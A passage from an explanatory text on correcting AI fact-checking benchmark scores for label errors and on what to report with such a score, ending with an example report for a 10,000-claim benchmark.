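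This all assumes that the rechecked labels are right. If the experts repeat the annotators' mistakes, the correction will be close to zero. Choi and colleagues point out that if the reliability of the human judgements is unknown, one judgement per answer is generally not enough to determine the model's true accuracy. Known-answer tests can help by showing how often the experts are wrong.

### What to report with a score

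A score on a search-based benchmark should come with an estimate of the share of wrong labels and an explanation of how the builder obtained that estimate. An estimate of 3% is much more reliable if people rechecked a random sample than if they rechecked only the claims that models disputed. The number of rechecked items also matters. If 12 labels in a sample of 400 are wrong, the estimate is 3%, but the true share could be anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%.

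Fiedler recommends stating whether a score is corrected, which method produced it, and whether the models being compared have the same error rates. Anyone reporting a score should also explain what its interval covers, since many intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for uncertainty about the labels.

The date of the search and the reference time belong in the report too, so that readers know which facts the labels reflect.

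Finally, the report should say how the score treats undecided claims, which can matter more than label errors, as the wide range of possible error rates for JSFactCheckBench showed. A complete statement for the 10,000-claim benchmark above might read:

> The model scored 87.4% on the original labels, which are based on searches from March 2026. Two people rechecked a random sample of 400 claims with new searches and found 12 wrong labels (3%). The corrected score is 89.9%, with a 95% interval of 88.2% to 91.6% that includes uncertainty from the recheck. We count "not enough information" as a label that the model must match, and we score ambiguous claims separately.
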